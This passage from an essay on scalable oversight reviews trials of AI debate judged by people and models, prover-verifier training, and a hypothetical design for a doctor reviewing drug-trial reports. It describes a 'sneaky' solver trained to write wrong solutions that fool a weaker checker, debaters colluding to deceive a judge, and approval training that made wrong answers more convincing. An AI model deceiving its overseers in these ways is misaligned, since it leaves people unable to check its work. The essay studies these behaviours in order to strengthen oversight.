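*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest human trial described here, with 507 participants. Each participant chose between two claims about a little-known scientific or technological topic, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft, then read a single exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people in each began with a false belief about the topic.

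| What people read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One-sided advice | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after a debate is unlikely to be chance, but it may not mean that people found the truth. People who forgot their first answers and tossed a coin would also have improved, from 41 to 50 per cent on average. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, too few to show that their final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is better than guessing. When Carro and colleagues added people who had read a debate before joining a group discussion, accuracy was about 61 per cent, which is harder to explain by luck.

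The discussions did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before them and 62.2 per cent after. Combining people's separate answers, with more weight for confident ones, gave 65.3 per cent. Physics students had gained a lot from talking in pairs, but unlike the participants here, they had not read both sides of the argument first.

Models judging the same kind of debate gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could be chance, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The gap with the debaters was widest for people and small models, yet people improved and Gemma got much worse. A weak model may therefore be a poor stand-in for a person in tests of oversight.

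Evidence on how debate changes as models improve is also mixed. Khan and colleagues and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues both found that stronger debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. But Elasky and colleagues report that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger model. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success rates fell in all four as the overseen model grew stronger. When one debater is a stronger model, its opponent normally is too, which protects the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* warns that this protection would fail if advanced debaters worked together to deceive the judge.

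### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Experts often leave out steps that a beginner needs, and models can learn to do the same. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for right answers. The model became more accurate, but people given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and made more mistakes. Late in training, many solutions were nearly unintelligible even when the answer was right.

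Their remedy was to reward the model for convincing a much smaller one. The training repeats three steps:

1. A small checker learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The large model learns two roles. As a helpful solver, it writes right solutions that the checker accepts, and as a sneaky solver, wrong ones that the checker accepts.
3. A fresh copy of the checker trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions.

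The reward depends on how far the checker's score is above the average for that problem. When a solution scores 0.6 above average, the helpful solver gets 0.6 if the solution is right and −0.6 if it is wrong, and the sneaky solver gets the reverse. Any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1 in either role.

By the end of training, people could check the helpful solver's work about as well as before, and its answers were considerably more accurate, though still less accurate than those of the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a legibility tax.

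The method worked when the checker had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's computing power. With a checker ten times smaller still, training became unstable and produced weak solvers whose work was hard to follow. With a checker as large as the solver, the answers were accurate but also hard to follow, perhaps because the sneaky solver could predict the checker's mistakes. The researchers say better settings might have helped in both cases.

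Training both models required correct answers. The process also produced a model that was good at hiding errors. People caught fewer of the sneaky solver's mistakes in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot with design flaws.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by separating solving from explaining. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that a checker can verify it. The solver doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy. The solutions looked easier to follow, but the researchers haven't yet tested this properly with people.

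### A reviewer who teaches and then sees the result

In a design closer to Betty's Brain, a person would give a model guidance, see what the model does with it and correct the guidance. Suppose a health agency uses a strong model to report on whether drug trials show that a treatment works. The reviewer is a doctor who is worse at statistics than the model. The agency has 80 old trials for which specialists have agreed on the right conclusion, and the reviewer hasn't seen those conclusions.

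The reviewer notices that a report ignores patients who dropped out. They write, "Count patients who drop out as not helped, because people often leave when a treatment isn't working," and add a worked example. The model then writes reports on 40 of the old trials, once with this guidance and once without.

Without the guidance, the model reaches the right conclusion on 28 of the 40 trials. With it, the model corrects 7 of the 12 wrong reports but gets 4 of the 28 right ones wrong, so 28 + 7 − 4 = 31 are right. The reviewer finds that most of the missing patients in those four trials had left because a clinic closed, and adds to the guidance that the rule doesn't apply when patients leave for reasons unrelated to the treatment. The agency tests the new version on the other 40 trials, since the reviewer has now seen the answers to the first 40.

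| Step | Basis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the reviewer in advance that a model will use the guidance | Classroom | Students who taught without warning learned no more on average than those who only studied |
| Have the reviewer record a verdict before seeing any AI opinion | Neither | Studies of advice suggest that people give more weight to their own view once they have one |
| Show the reviewer one critique by another model | Model | One critique gave some weaker judges nearly all the benefit of a debate |
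| Ask for a rule, a reason and an example | Classroom and model | Tutors learn more when they build on what they know; models generalised from reasons when examples agreed with them |
| Run the model with and without the guidance | Neither | This is an ordinary experimental control |
| Show the reviewer the results on fresh cases | Classroom | Pupils kept correcting maps that gave their agents wrong answers, and children at the balance beam improved more when they saw the outcome |
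| Revise the guidance and test it on unseen cases | Model, for the revision | A model improved at one task after rewriting its examples in response to students' errors |

The run without guidance matters more here than it would with Betty, because a strong model can be right despite bad advice or wrong despite good advice. A reviewer who saw only the 31 right answers might take credit for all of them, although the model would have got 24 of them right without guidance.

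The critique could also do harm. A reviewer who accepts it without checking will be in the same position as the gpt-oss judge. The reviewer should have to point to the trial record that supports each objection, which would take longer but might teach them more.

The agency should not train the model to win the reviewer's approval, because such training has taught models to make wrong answers more convincing. It can leave the guidance in the prompt and use the old trials to decide whether to keep it.

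Known answers are the hardest part to replace. For work that no specialist can judge, the agency might use past cases whose outcomes later became clear, or plant errors in reports, but guidance that works on those cases could still fail on harder ones. None of the experiments above tested the whole sequence, so its parts might not work together.

### Would engineers have found all this anyway?

A sceptic can point out that AI researchers developed these designs without drawing on classroom research. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, and its theory draws on interactive proofs, the branch of computer science that studies how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover. Kirchner and colleagues took their checking game from the same field. Any competent engineer would also test guidance on new cases, compare the results with those obtained without guidance,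 and fix what went wrong.

The analogy with teaching has also led to some poor predictions. Although tutees' questions help tutors, judges' questions did not improve debates. Discussion helped students but not people who had just read a debate. Even when a classroom idea did seem to work for models, researchers had to test it on models to find out. On this view, the comparison with teaching only gives familiar names to methods that must be judged by their own results.

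This argument is convincing when both teacher and learner are models. Nobody needs the protégé effect to design a loss function.

The evidence is weaker when the supervisor is a person. Most of the experiments above measured the judge's verdict or the model's accuracy, but didn't test whether judges were better at finding errors without help a month later. An engineer who looked only at those scores could build a system that works well this year while its overseers slowly lose the ability to check it. Research on tutors can help engineers decide what to measure, and it suggests details that are easy to miss, such as telling reviewers beforehand that they will have to teach.

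According to Quanta Magazine, debate researchers Irving and Amanda Askell made a similar point in 2019. They argued that AI research needs more work on how people make decisions and judge arguments, because researchers can't set up a good debate without knowing this. The 2026 trial supports their argument, since people and weaker models responded differently to the same kind of debate.

Engineers might still discover these details by trial and error, but trials with people are slow and expensive, so it helps to know which to run first. The agency could test whether the classroom ideas help by giving half its reviewers the full design and the other half a version without the advance warning or the results on fresh cases. If both groups were equally good at finding errors in new reports a few weeks later, and their guidance worked equally well, the sceptic would be right about this design.
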